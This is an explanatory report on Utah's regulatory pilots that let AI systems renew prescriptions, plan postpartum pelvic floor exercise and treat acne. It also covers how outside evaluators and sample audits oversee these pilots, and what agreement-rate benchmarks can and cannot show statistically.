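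Ordinary clinics can miss cases like this too. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy linked approving renewals from a queue to errors in medicine lists when patients move between care settings. Precise national figures on how closely clinicians review each renewal are scarce. An AI that asks every patient about new medicines could do better than a rushed clinician, if the patient remembers to mention them.

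A problem without symptoms is harder to detect. Suppose Ruth feels well, but her blood pressure has risen to 165/95 and she has no monitor at home. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so her answers would all sound reassuring. The AI would escalate only if it asked for a recent reading and treated a missing one as a reason to stop. The reviewing physician might see the same answers and approve the renewal, which would then count as agreement with the AI. Ruth's main protection would be the limit on renewals, which eventually forces a visit where someone can measure her blood pressure.

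### How the pilot differs from the earlier two

The August AI, Doctronic and Legion Health pilots have nearly identical terms on what the AI may do. They differ more clearly in the companies' backgrounds and in how the state reviews proposals.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes August AI's task in general terms, as authorising routine prescription refills. That makes it closer to Doctronic's task than to Legion Health's. Legion Health's pilot covers only psychiatric medicines, and the Utah Department of Commerce calls its approach "intentionally narrow".

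Unlike Doctronic, which already sold video visits with physicians, August AI built its audience as a free source of health information. Every company in the programme must employ a licensed physician whose name appears on the renewals, so August AI needs a clinical operation behind its chatbot. How well that operation handles escalated cases will matter as much to patients as the chatbot's accuracy.

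The review process has also changed since Doctronic applied. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that it presents clinical proposals to the Medical Licensing Board's AI working group before approval, that outside clinicians also review them, and that most applicants go through several rounds of revision. August AI signed after the group was in place, so the Board's members had a chance to object before any patient used the system.

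August AI's pilot probably shares a practical weakness with Doctronic's. Drug Topics (2026) observed that Doctronic's process requires patients to request a renewal themselves, online, with a photograph of an old label. This may exclude people who are uncomfortable with technology, and it does not solve the problem for someone who finds out at the pharmacy counter that no refills are left. August's users already know how to talk to a chatbot, so the pilot's results may understate the first problem.

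### Whether the service has started

The pilot had not begun when ASCO AI in Oncology covered it on 8 October 2026, or by the middle of that month, so there were no agreement rates, escalation figures or safety reports from Utah patients. Doctronic's first detailed results came about five months after its launch, so August AI would probably not have comparable figures before spring 2027, even if its pilot started promptly.

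## Expect Fitness: postpartum physical therapy planned by AI

Expect Fitness's platform would assess a woman's symptoms and draft an exercise plan for her pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder, womb and bowel. It would choose the treatment itself, whereas August AI may only continue one that a clinician has already chosen. Expect Fitness's pilot had not begun by mid-October 2026.

### The company

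The Office identifies the participant only as Expect Fitness. This is almost certainly Expect Fitness, Inc., a for-profit company in New York whose app already includes pelvic floor exercises. Dara Cook, its chief executive and cofounder, spent 20 years at MTV. In Wharton Magazine's *MTV to Maternal Health*, she recalls belonging to five gyms at once and finding that even the best of them only modified ordinary classes for pregnant women. She wanted a gym for expectant mothers but didn't know how to run one, so the company became an app, because she knew how to make videos.

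Expect Fitness's main selling point is that obstetrician-gynaecologists approve every workout. According to MIT Solve's *Expect Fitness, Inc* (2025), the company's own entry in a global health competition, 17 practising physicians lead the review, including doctors from Tufts Medical Center and the University of Chicago. The company also used AI to produce an audio-only pelvic floor programme, which a physical therapist designed and a urogynaecologist (a specialist in pelvic floor disorders) approved.

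That programme aims to strengthen the pelvic floor and reduce leakage without a device or an in-person appointment, according to MTEC's directory entry *Expect Fitness*. Expect Fitness says in its App Store listing that users can also follow their progress through the phases of a pelvic floor programme and share their activity with a physical therapist or doula.

People chose the exercises for the audio programme, and AI helped make the recording. In Utah, AI would decide which exercises suit a particular woman. Even if doctors have approved every exercise, the software can still pick the wrong one for her, so the company's medical review is much less reassuring about the selection than about the exercises themselves.

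### The conditions and their usual treatment

Pregnancy and birth stretch and sometimes injure the pelvic floor. The risk is higher after a vaginal delivery, particularly if the baby is large or the doctor uses a vacuum device. A weak pelvic floor can cause stress incontinence, in which urine leaks when a woman coughs, laughs or lifts something. She may also have pain during sex or bowel movements, or a prolapse, in which an organ drops and bulges into the vagina.

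Abdominal separation, or diastasis recti, is another common change. The two long muscles at the front of the abdomen move apart as the womb grows, and the gap doesn't always close by itself after birth. The Office's descriptions of the Utah pilot mention the pelvic floor but not the abdomen, so a woman whose only problem is abdominal separation may not qualify.

A physical therapist usually starts by asking about the birth and the symptoms, then watches how the patient stands, breathes and moves. If the patient agrees, the therapist may also examine the pelvic floor internally to feel whether the muscles are weak, tense or injured. Weak muscles usually need strengthening through squeezing exercises. But tense muscles can cause pain, and a woman who has them may get worse if she does these exercises before she has learned to relax. Some people push down when they mean to squeeze. A therapist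 can spot and correct this in the first session, but a questionnaire would probably miss it.

### Access to therapy in Utah

Patients in Utah can see a physical therapist without a doctor's referral, but many health plans require them to see a primary care provider first, according to ChoosePT's *Utah Breaks Down Barriers to Health Care*. ChoosePT presents a 2025 state law as the solution because it lets patients choose a physical therapist as their first point of contact.

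The Utah Legislature's *Physical Therapist Practice Amendments* (2025) allows insurers to let patients choose a physical therapist as their primary care provider, but doesn't require it. The choice applies only to neuromusculoskeletal conditions (those of the nerves, muscles and bones). A new mother whose insurer doesn't offer this choice may still need to see a doctor before the insurer will pay for physical therapy.

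Distance is less of an obstacle, because human therapists already treat pelvic floor problems by video. Origin, which offers such sessions, asks patients to wear shorts and a tank top so the therapist can see the relevant muscles. The therapist builds a programme around the equipment the patient has at home, and the patient sometimes uses her child as a weight. Origin tells patients they will never have to show their genitals on camera.

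A video session still takes a therapist's time, and the patient has to be free when the therapist is. Expect Fitness describes a similar problem at the in-person exercise clinic for pregnant women run by its research partner, the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The company says that typically only wealthy women with childcare and no job can attend. An app that a mother can use at any hour would solve the scheduling problem and might also cost her less, depending on what Expect Fitness charges and whether insurers cover it.

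Even a fairly basic exercise plan could be an improvement for a woman who would otherwise get no treatment. But a woman who would otherwise have seen a therapist by video would lose having a trained person watch her move, and the platform would have to make up for that.

### What the agreement permits

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Physical Therapy* lists the laws that govern the profession, mainly the Physical Therapist Practice Act and an accompanying rule. The agreement treats the platform as meeting the requirement that a physical therapist manage each patient's care.

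The company needs this relief because lawmakers wrote the 2009 Act with people in mind. The *Physical Therapy Practice Act*, in Utah LexGraph's unofficial copy, defines "general supervision" as oversight of "an individual", which ordinarily means a human being. That definition covers a therapist supervising an assistant, but it is hard to apply to software.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy authorises the platform to provide only these services:

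- **Assessments.** These are the scored questionnaires about problems such as leakage and pain.
- **Symptom screenings.** The system checks for signs that she needs a clinician instead of, or before, an exercise plan.
- **Conservative physical therapy exercises.** "Conservative" means treatment without surgery or medicines.
- **Care management tools.** The Office does not define these, but the progress tracking in the company's existing app is a likely example.

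The platform therefore can't prescribe a medicine for an overactive bladder or recommend surgery for a prolapse. The company also can't use the agreement to offer other services, because each agreement covers one product and one defined set of tasks. A mother whose wrist hurts from lifting her baby, for example, would have to get care elsewhere.

The pilot is not limited to postpartum women, so its patients could vary widely. They could include a 30-year-old who had her first baby a few months ago and a 62-year-old who has had incontinence for a decade. The two may report similar symptoms on a questionnaire, but the causes may be quite different.

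The Office says that each clinical agreement identifies licensed professionals who are responsible for the tool's work, and that their usual licensing standards still apply. The relief for Expect Fitness complicates this, because once the platform counts as managing a patient's care, a professional could be responsible for a plan he or she has never seen.

### Who reviewed the proposal

Physical therapists probably had a chance to comment before the agreement was final. The Office says it presents clinical proposals to the relevant licensing boards as well as to the Medical Licensing Board's working group. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *2nd Agenda Physical and Occupational Therapy Licensing Board* (2026) lists an appointment with the Office on 9 June, almost four months before Expect Fitness signed. The agenda gives no topic, so they may have discussed AI in general.

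The Office also relies on a network of clinical advisers. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists 12 of them, including a pharmacist, a physician assistant and a paediatric emergency doctor. It lists none of them as a physical therapist or an obstetrician. The list is partial, and the Office can bring in other specialists. But the state also uses the slides to ask the board for help with about 40 new proposals, which is a lot of work for part-time reviewers.

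### Warning signs that need a clinician

Every care pathway pilot has "hard stops", rules that automatically block a patient or refer her to a human. The Office has described Nolla Health's hard stops in some detail but said less about Expect Fitness's. The table gives examples of what a safe protocol would need to catch. These examples come from ordinary medical practice, not from the agreement.

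| Symptom | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Heavy bleeding or fever soon after birth | Haemorrhage or infection |
| A swollen, painful calf, or sudden breathlessness | A blood clot |
| Severe headache or disturbed vision soon after birth | Dangerously high blood pressure |
| Numbness around the genitals, or inability to pass urine | Pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine |
| Blood in the urine, or vaginal bleeding after menopause | Infection, or possibly cancer |

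None of these is rare enough to ignore, and most need attention within hours. Exercise would treat none of them.

When the app asks about warning signs matters as much as which ones it asks about. Suppose a patient named Hannah enrols ten weeks after giving birth because she leaks when she runs. Her answers reveal no warning signs, the system drafts a strengthening plan, and a clinician approves it. Two weeks later her calf begins to ache. She might have worried about a clot if she had not been exercising, but now she can attribute the pain to her workouts, and she may not mention it unless the app asks about it before each session. A single screening at enrolment would miss the problem.

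The system could also make a less obvious mistake in Hannah's case. If she has pain during sex as well as leakage, tense muscles may be part of the problem, but a system that gave most weight to her leakage score would still recommend strengthening. To avoid this, the protocol would need to treat a combination of symptoms as a reason to escalate, even when neither would be enough alone.

The Office says patients in any active pilot can request a free telehealth consultation with a licensed physician at any hour. This is valuable in an emergency but less useful to a woman who can't tell whether she is doing an exercise correctly, because that is a question for a physical therapist.

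### When a plan could reach a patient unchecked

Expect Fitness starts under prior review. The Office has published three review stages for care pathway pilots, but worded them for prescriptions. The last column of the table shows what each stage would mean for exercise plans if the Office applied it in the same way.

| Stage | Published rule for prescriptions | Equivalent for an exercise plan |
|---|---|---|
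| 1 | Two independent Utah-licensed physicians approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | Nobody starts a plan until clinicians have approved it |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the fact | A woman could exercise for several days before anyone checks her plan |
| 3 | Physicians audit at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement | Most plans might never have a human check |

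A care plan could therefore reach a patient unchecked as early as stage 2, a possibility Vaidya raised when the state announced the pilots. In stage 3, a flawed plan might never be noticed unless the patient complains or the monthly sample includes it.

To apply for stage 2, a company must show at least 95% agreement between its AI and the physicians, with no missed hard stops, across hundreds of cases. The rule on hard stops is easy to apply to physical therapy. The agreement rule is harder to apply, because two good therapists may give the same patient different exercises. The 95% threshold could be easy to reach if reviewers count any acceptable plan as agreement, but it may be impossible if they expect the plan they would have written themselves.

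A better question for the reviewers would be whether they would change anything that affects the patient's safety or recovery. The published stages require physician reviewers, but many physicians have little training in pelvic floor exercise, and a pelvic health therapist would be better able to notice a poor plan.

Under the Office's emergency procedure, a company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure to the state within 24 hours, and the AI then goes back to full human review. This should work well for a sudden injury, but a bad exercise plan is more likely to cause harm gradually, such as pain that worsens over months or a prolapse that slowly becomes more noticeable. Because no single day would look like an emergency, the pattern would have to show up in the monthly safety reports and patient complaints.

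### Evidence on guided exercise

Pelvic floor muscle training is the standard first treatment for stress incontinence, and randomised trials have found that it reduces leakage. Trials of apps that guide women through it have also reported improvements, so Expect Fitness's platform could plausibly help women with straightforward leakage.

The evidence is thinner for the pilot's other patients. Researchers have followed relatively few women through physical therapy after birth, and few studies include patients who had more than one visit after six weeks postpartum. This makes it hard to say how much or how quickly a typical new mother should expect to improve, even with a human therapist. Without that baseline, the Office will struggle to judge whether a woman on an AI-made plan is doing well.

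App trials also leave the AI's main tasks largely untested. In a typical trial, researchers screen the participants, exclude those with worrying symptoms and give everyone in the treatment group the same programme. The Utah platform would do the screening and choose the exercises itself, so a good result from a fixed programme would be little evidence that software can recognise women who should not follow it.

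The company's own figures are even less relevant to the pilot. In its 2025 entry, it claims that maternal fitness saves $3,000 per pregnancy. In another statement to MIT Solve, it says that maternal fitness across a population should reduce maternal deaths by 12% to 23%, and that mothers ranked its app "best in class for safety" in a McKinsey survey. The first two figures are about fitness during and around pregnancy, not the treatment of pelvic floor problems. The survey measured how safe mothers thought the app was and did not count injuries.

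A more informative trial would randomly assign women to an AI-made plan, a fixed app programme or a plan from a physical therapist. After three months, researchers could compare leakage and pain across the groups and have a clinician examine a sample of the women the AI had cleared for exercise. If the fixed programme did as well as the AI-made plans, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk of letting AI make the plan.

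### Nolla Health's acne agreement

In Nolla Health's pilot, the AI also starts treatment but chooses from a much shorter list. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the company's legal name is Magic Health, Inc., and a subsidiary also signed.

The AI may diagnose acne and prescribe only low-risk medicines applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any oral medicine, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin (Accutane), a drug that can cause serious birth defects.

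The system must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne, organ impairment or a known reason to avoid the medicines. Acne is most common in teenagers, so the age limit excludes many people who might want the service. The breastfeeding rule would also exclude many of Expect Fitness's postpartum patients.

Nolla Health follows the three stages as published, starting with two physicians for each early prescription. The 95% agreement rate is easier to interpret for Nolla than for Expect Fitness, because a doctor reviewing a patient's case can judge fairly quickly whether azelaic acid is a reasonable choice. An exercise plan has many more parts, including the type of exercise, number of repetitions and how fast to progress, and a reviewer may agree with some of them and not others.

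### How much harm a mistake could do

| Mistake | Likely harm | Chance of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acne cream | Irritated skin, or months without improvement | Usually good once the patient stops, though untreated acne can scar |
| Wrong exercise plan | More pain or leakage, or months without improvement | Usually good, but recovery may be slow |
| Missed warning sign | Late treatment of a clot, an infection or cancer | Sometimes none |

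The pilots look about equally risky on the first two rows. Most people who get the wrong cream or exercises will lose time and some comfort, and a clinician can then try something else. Skin irritation is easy to see, but a woman whose exercises are making her worse may blame the birth or decide that she isn't trying hard enough.

The pilots differ far more in the danger of missing a warning sign. An adult with mild acne is usually healthy otherwise, while a woman who has just given birth is at one of the riskier points of her life. Expect Fitness lists hypertension, haemorrhage and infection among the leading causes of maternal death, and all three can appear after the birth. Its symptom screening therefore matters more to safety than its choice of exercises. The Office is right to require no missed hard stops, but this covers only the warning signs in the protocol. If the protocol omits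 calf pain, for example, the platform could miss a clot without violating the requirement.

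## University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and the outside evaluators

University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health have signed agreements with the state that set standing terms under which they may propose AI pilots later. As of mid-October 2026, neither was testing an AI product on patients under those agreements. Outside evaluators will help vet the health systems' proposals, along with new ones from start-ups.

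### What the two health systems signed

News reports made the hospitals' role sound more advanced than it was. KPCW reported that the Office had signed contracts with the two health systems and other companies "to test tools and report back". Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, wrote that the hospitals had "signed on". A reader could conclude that the hospitals were already testing an AI product, supplying patients to August AI or checking other companies' tools.

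The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists five companies with clinical pilots in its FAQ: Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. The list includes neither hospital system and gives no task for either, so it supports none of those readings.

The agreements don't yet specify a tool, clinical area, patient group or start date. They have no end date, although each pilot under them would have one.

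The Office's general rules require direct human oversight when any pilot launches, so a hospital's AI would begin under prior review. If the AI wrote first prescriptions, the published rule for care pathway pilots would require two physicians to approve each one.

The hospital would also have to file the programme's usual monthly and quarterly reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects the public version of the quarterly report to include at least:

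- the pilot's current phase;
- the date of each move to a new phase, and the results that justified it;
- how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, compared with how often they disagree with each other;
- a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI.

The Office tells the public that each agreement covers a single company, a single product and a fixed list of tasks. A standing agreement names no product, so it can't meet that description until the hospital adds one. Each hospital pilot should therefore need its own written terms, and the standing agreement probably just saves the parties from renegotiating the parts that stay the same. Patients will need to see each pilot's terms to find out what its AI system is allowed to do.

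### Why a hospital would need an agreement

Hospitals already employ licensed clinicians, so they normally don't need relief from the licensing rules to use the many AI products that leave a clinician in charge. In its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, the State of Utah lists several such uses that already benefit patients and clinicians when done well, including software that takes notes during a visit, help with paperwork, and OpenEvidence, a tool that answers clinicians' medical questions.

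A health system would need regulatory relief if it wanted an AI system to renew a medicine or start a treatment before a clinician had looked at the case. By signing, both health systems have kept open the option of testing this use of AI. According to University of Utah Health's *People*, its chief executive, Bob Carter, champions a vision of "an AI-forward health system". That is a general ambition, not a plan for a particular product.

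Some hospital proposals may need only a clear answer about what the current rules allow. The Utah Legislature also provided for "joint interpretation agreements", which, judging by the name, would settle how a rule applies without relaxing it.

### Dermatology

Nolla Health's acne service is the only dermatology pilot the state announced in October. Stevens said the new pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and postpartum physical therapy, which correspond to August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. Vaidya also counted three new pilots, so there is no sign of a separate skin project at either hospital system.

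Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). A health system that later wanted to use AI for acne or another skin condition would need its own terms, because Nolla's agreement covers only Nolla.

### What a health system could add

A hospital's biggest advantage over a start-up is the patient's record, which would give it much of the information Doctronic lacks. Doctronic's critics objected that its AI makes decisions without one, and the state's slides for the board list better requirements for records and continuity of care among the improvements to that pilot.

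Ruth, the invented patient, had no symptoms when her blood pressure rose to 165/95, and August AI might renew her tablets because all her answers sounded reassuring. If she were an Intermountain patient and a nurse there had measured her blood pressure last month, Intermountain's AI could have access to the reading before asking her anything. But the reading might be missing if she had gone to a clinic outside Intermountain.

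Hospitals are also better at following up. A hospital physician who takes over an escalated case can order a blood test and book a visit. Months later, the hospital can check whether the patient came to its emergency department or was admitted. A start-up may never learn this unless the patient reports it.

This could produce much better evidence than the pilots have so far. Agreement rates show whether a physician would have made the same decision as the AI, but a hospital could track what happened to patients by counting falls, kidney injuries and emergency visits. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) interviewed Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, which develops guidance on AI in medicine. Anderson thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that its tools work, not policy.

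Hospitals usually have their own review bodies. A pharmacy committee decides which medicines the hospital uses, an institutional review board examines research on patients, and other committees investigate injuries. These bodies could object to a pilot or halt it without waiting for the state. A young company may have nothing comparable. Hospital committees may still find it hard to resist a project that senior management wants.

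The main drawback of a hospital pilot is that it may not reach the people the state most wants to help. The Office defends the renewal pilots partly by arguing that many Utah adults have no regular doctor. A hospital that recruited its own patients would mostly be testing AI on people who already get care. Good results there would be weak evidence that Doctronic or August AI works well, because a system that does well with a full record could do badly when it has to rely on a patient's memory.

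The financial incentives also differ. A start-up that charges per renewal loses money when a physician has to step in. A hospital that earns money from visits has less reason to avoid escalation and might prefer an overcautious system. Neither incentive is ideal, but the hospital's is safer because it favors escalating too often.

People the state consulted also worried that AI could come between patients and the providers they trust, and that rural health systems would struggle with the transition. Working with the two large systems helps with the first worry but does little for a small rural hospital that can't afford its own AI team.

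### How the Office vets a proposal

The Office and the Division put each clinical proposal through four steps, and the Office is now adding outside evaluators. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the process in this order:

1. The Office looks at what the AI would do, which rules the company wants the Division to relax, and how risky the work is. It also identifies anything the company still has to explain.
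2. Independent clinicians and the Office's Clinical AI Advisory Network assess the evidence, the risks to patients and the proposed safeguards.
3. The Office presents the proposal to the Medical Licensing Board's AI working group and to other relevant licensing boards.
4. The company revises the proposal. It may have to exclude more patients, shorten its formulary or tighten its rules for escalation.
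5. For new proposals, evaluators approved by the Office also carry out clinical and technical vetting.

The Office lists the fifth check last but doesn't number it, so evaluators may start work earlier. That would be sensible, since a company can fix a fault more easily before the final round of revisions.

The independent clinicians in step 2 are volunteers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Call for Reviewers* (2026), they have about a week to assess a full proposal. They usually give their views in a meeting with the Office's research team, and written feedback is optional. They can come from any health profession and don't need a Utah licence.

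In a week, a good clinician can spot a dangerous medicine on a formulary or a missing question about pregnancy, but reading a proposal is a poor way to find faults in software. If the reviewer writes nothing down, the only record of an objection may be the notes of the office deciding whether to approve the pilot.

The Office particularly wants reviewers in primary care, paediatrics, ophthalmology, endocrinology, nutrition and oncology. These fields may reflect what is covered in the roughly 40 proposals it asked the medical board to help evaluate. Ophthalmology, for example, would fit Boyd's interest in using AI to diagnose pink eye.

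The working group in step 3 grew out of the dispute over Doctronic. In its letter calling for the pilot's suspension, the Utah Medical Licensing Board wrote that medical professionals must review every proposal before the state puts it into effect. The Department of Commerce responded that state law did not require it to consult the board (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). If the department is right, the Office could legally stop consulting the working group.

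For now the two sides seem to be cooperating. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) put two questions on the agenda for the board's AI discussion: how best to advise the Office, and which experts the Office should engage. According to slides from the State of Utah, the working group reviews what each AI system would do and the evidence on its competence, supervision and monitoring, then makes recommendations to the board.

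The same slides list gaps in regulation, including the lack of a standard way to report near misses, bias and adverse events. The working group can't close that gap by reviewing proposals, because it concerns what happens after launch, but outside evaluators could help.

### Who the evaluators are and what they do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced the partnerships with "Third-Party Evaluators" in the headline of its October press release. In its FAQ, the office describes the organisations that audit care pathway pilots as "independent technical auditing firms and academic health organizations", without naming them or explaining who pays them.

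The Office approves the evaluators, but it could either assign one to each company or let companies pick from an approved list. If companies pick, evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because one known for failing the products it tests may struggle to find clients. The same problem arises if the company pays the evaluator directly. The safest arrangement would be for the Office to assign the evaluators and pay them from public money or a fee charged to every applicant.

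Before a pilot begins, evaluators will check the clinical and technical aspects of the proposal. This requirement applies only to new proposals, so August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla Health apparently signed without having to meet it. Any pilot the two health systems propose would presumably have to meet it. The Office hasn't made clear whether proposals already waiting count as new.

Doctronic's pilot already involved some testing by outsiders, but outside vetting now becomes a regular part of the process. That should help a small office with about 40 proposals to review.

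During the care pathway pilots, the auditing firms and academic organisations review logs of the AI's decisions and stress-test its guardrails, so that the state doesn't have to rely only on the company's own claims. In the renewal pilots, the Office checks the key figures itself, but the State of Utah also lists "third-party validation of reported data" among the improvements to Doctronic's pilot. It is less clear whether August AI and Legion Health will have an outside auditor.

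These audits will matter more as the pilots advance and physicians check only a sample of cases. An outside audit may then be one of the few ways to catch an error that the company's own staff keep missing. Public Citizen warned in its May letter that human review could become "episodic rather than continuous".

Auditors see decision logs with the patients' identities removed, which protects privacy and still lets them check whether the AI followed its rules. Suppose Hannah, the invented postpartum patient, tells Expect Fitness that she has no warning signs and receives a strengthening plan. An auditor could confirm from the log that the system asked the required questions and responded correctly to her answers.

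But the log wouldn't show that she went to hospital with a blood clot three weeks later unless she or the company reported it. To find such cases, someone would have to match the pilot's patients to hospital records under strict privacy rules. The two health systems hold many of those records, so they could make the audits much more informative even if they never ran a pilot.

The Office doesn't mention any duty for the outside evaluators to publish their findings. The public can read the agreements, the companies' quarterly reports and the Office's annual report to the Legislature, which is due before 30 November. Anyone can also request other documents under the state's public records law.

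That may not work for an evaluator's findings on a proposal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says on its *Contact Us* page that it treats application materials as protected records. If it treats evaluations the same way, patients could join a pilot without being able to read what the independent evaluators found. Publishing a summary with trade secrets removed would solve most of this problem.

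The Office gives evaluators no power to stop a pilot themselves. Certain emergencies automatically return a care pathway pilot to full human review, but an evaluator's warning does not. An evaluator who found a dangerous weakness before it hurt anyone would have to persuade the Office to act. The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

### Conflicts of interest

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists 21 members. Four hold posts at the University of Utah and four work for Intermountain Health, so more than a third have ties to organisations that have signed agreements with the Office. The members advise on proposals, but the Office makes every decision.

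If Intermountain proposes a pilot, members of the network could be reviewing their own colleagues' work. They could also review start-ups that compete with their employer, and see plans that are still confidential. The Office may share applications with the network, though a company can ask the Office to protect trade secrets.

Several other members work in the industry. Mark Sendak runs the company Vega Health, Kate Eisenberg works on the Dyna AI product at EBSCO, and Ryan Morley is a partner at SpringTide Ventures. Lucy Orr Ewing is director of strategy and policy at the Coalition for Health AI, Anderson's organisation.

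None of this shows that anyone has given biased advice. People who understand clinical AI tend to work for organisations that build, buy or study it, and a small state has few such people. The network also extends beyond the Office's supporters to include Michelle Mello, who has publicly criticised the terms of Doctronic's pilot, and Jennifer Dailey-Provost, a legislator from the minority party.

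The Office still needs a clear rule that network members disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that affect their employers. Its page on the network includes no such rule. When the Office selects people to consult under one part of the Act, the Utah Legislature tells it to consider their knowledge of AI, expertise in AI policy and relevant experience, but doesn't list independence.

The volunteer reviewers are harder to check because the Office keeps their names from the company and the public unless they ask for credit. Reviewers can therefore criticise a proposal without worrying about the company's reaction, but only the Office can tell whether a reviewer has invested in a competitor.

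University of Utah Health is part of a public university, so when it proposes a pilot, one part of the state will be asking another to relax the rules. It would also fit the Office's description of an academic health organisation, so it could become an evaluator. It shouldn't audit its own pilots, and Intermountain or a start-up could reasonably object to being judged by a competitor. An academic centre in another state, with no financial ties to the company under review, would be a better choice.

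## What the safety benchmarks can and cannot show

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". Outside evaluators can check a pilot's records, but the Office has to decide whether those records justify ending prior review. It relies mainly on how often clinicians agree with the AI or, in Doctronic's case, on the number of prescriptions filled. The strength of that evidence depends on how many cases the clinicians check and whether they would notice a mistake.

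### How much 250 clean renewals can rule out

Even if physicians review 250 renewals of blood pressure medicines and find no serious errors, the AI may still make serious errors, just as a die can go ten rolls without showing a six.

If *p* is the chance of a serious error in any one renewal, the chance of 250 in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^250. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

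(1 − *p*)^250 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

The true error rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2%, or one renewal in 84, which is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this bound.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that 250 renewals contain none | Expected errors in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 5% | 120 |
| 0.5% | 29% | 50 |
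| 0.1% | 78% | 10 |

The last column illustrates an argument that John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, made in Fortune (2026): even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. To lower the upper bound on the serious error rate to 0.1%, physicians would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error.

Doctronic's revised rule counts 250 prescriptions in each medication group, so the 1.2% bound applies to each group separately. If all nine groups on the formulary had no errors in their 250 prescriptions, the bound for the whole list would be about 0.13%, but that is an average, and the error rate for blood thinners could be much higher.

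The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2.4%.

The care pathway pilots have a similar problem with hard stops. A perfect record across hundreds of cases is weak evidence unless enough of those patients should have triggered a hard stop. If only 20 out of 300 should have, catching all 20 is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. Testers could get a better estimate by running several hundred invented patients who should trigger a hard stop through the system.

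### What a 10% sample can miss

If the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month, two of them wrong, and physicians check a random 10%, each wrong renewal has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that both are left out is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the physicians would find no errors in about four months out of five.

If the AI kept making two errors a month, the physicians would have a 92% chance of finding at least one within a year. But by then 24 patients would have received a wrong renewal, and on average the physicians would have found only two or three of the errors.

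Sampling is better at detecting frequent errors. With 20 wrong renewals among the 1,000, the chance of missing all of them falls to 12%. The Office can therefore use a sample to detect that a system has become much worse, but sampling gives an individual patient little protection. Physicians could make better use of the same effort by checking, for example, every blood thinner renewal and a smaller share of statin renewals.

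### What counts as agreement

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate leaves out the AI's escalations, and physicians agreed with only 69% of those, according to TechTarget. With 28 of every 100 requests escalated, physicians agreed with the AI on about 85 of every 100 overall (72 × 0.91 + 28 × 0.69). The 91% is more relevant to safety, because an unnecessary escalation usually only delays the patient. But how hard a 95% benchmark is to meet depends on which decisions the company counts.

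*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the definition can change the result. The study ran an AI model on the records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician graded its output.

- The AI and the clinician agreed on whether the patient had a medication problem in 95.7% of cases. The AI flagged all 206 patients with a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 without one.
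- Its output was fully correct in only 46.9% of cases, meaning that it found every problem and proposed a suitable response, or rightly found nothing to fix.

Most of the failures came from misjudging the patient's situation. In one case, the AI recommended restarting four kinds of heart medicine for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them nine months earlier. Only 14% came from factual mistakes, such as giving the wrong ingredients for a brand of tablet.

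The model dates from August 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. A full medication review is also harder than a renewal, where the AI mainly decides whether to continue a medicine or escalate. Still, the same outputs scored 96% by one definition of success and 47% by another.

Physicians also disagree with each other, as Doctronic's second reviews showed. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on clinical consultations, physicians who labelled the same material reached a kappa of 0.784, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI can therefore fall short of 100% agreement with physicians without being wrong. It can also reach a high rate by making the same mistakes as its reviewers.

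Nobody has established what accuracy rate is safe. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions" (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

The Office describes physicians reviewing each refill "the AI recommends", which suggests that they see the AI's answer before they decide. Seeing the answer first can raise the agreement rate without any improvement in the AI.

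The clinician in the NHS study also saw the AI's answer first, and the researchers tried to measure the effect. They ran the system ten times on each patient, and when it had first found no problem, it found none again only 62.9% of the time. They calculated that a system this inconsistent should have agreed with the clinician in at most 87.8% of cases. It agreed in 95.7%, so they estimated that seeing the answer first raised agreement by at least 7.9 percentage points. This is a rough estimate based on one clinician, but an effect of that size could lift a true agreement rate of 88% past Utah's 95% threshold for care pathway pilots.

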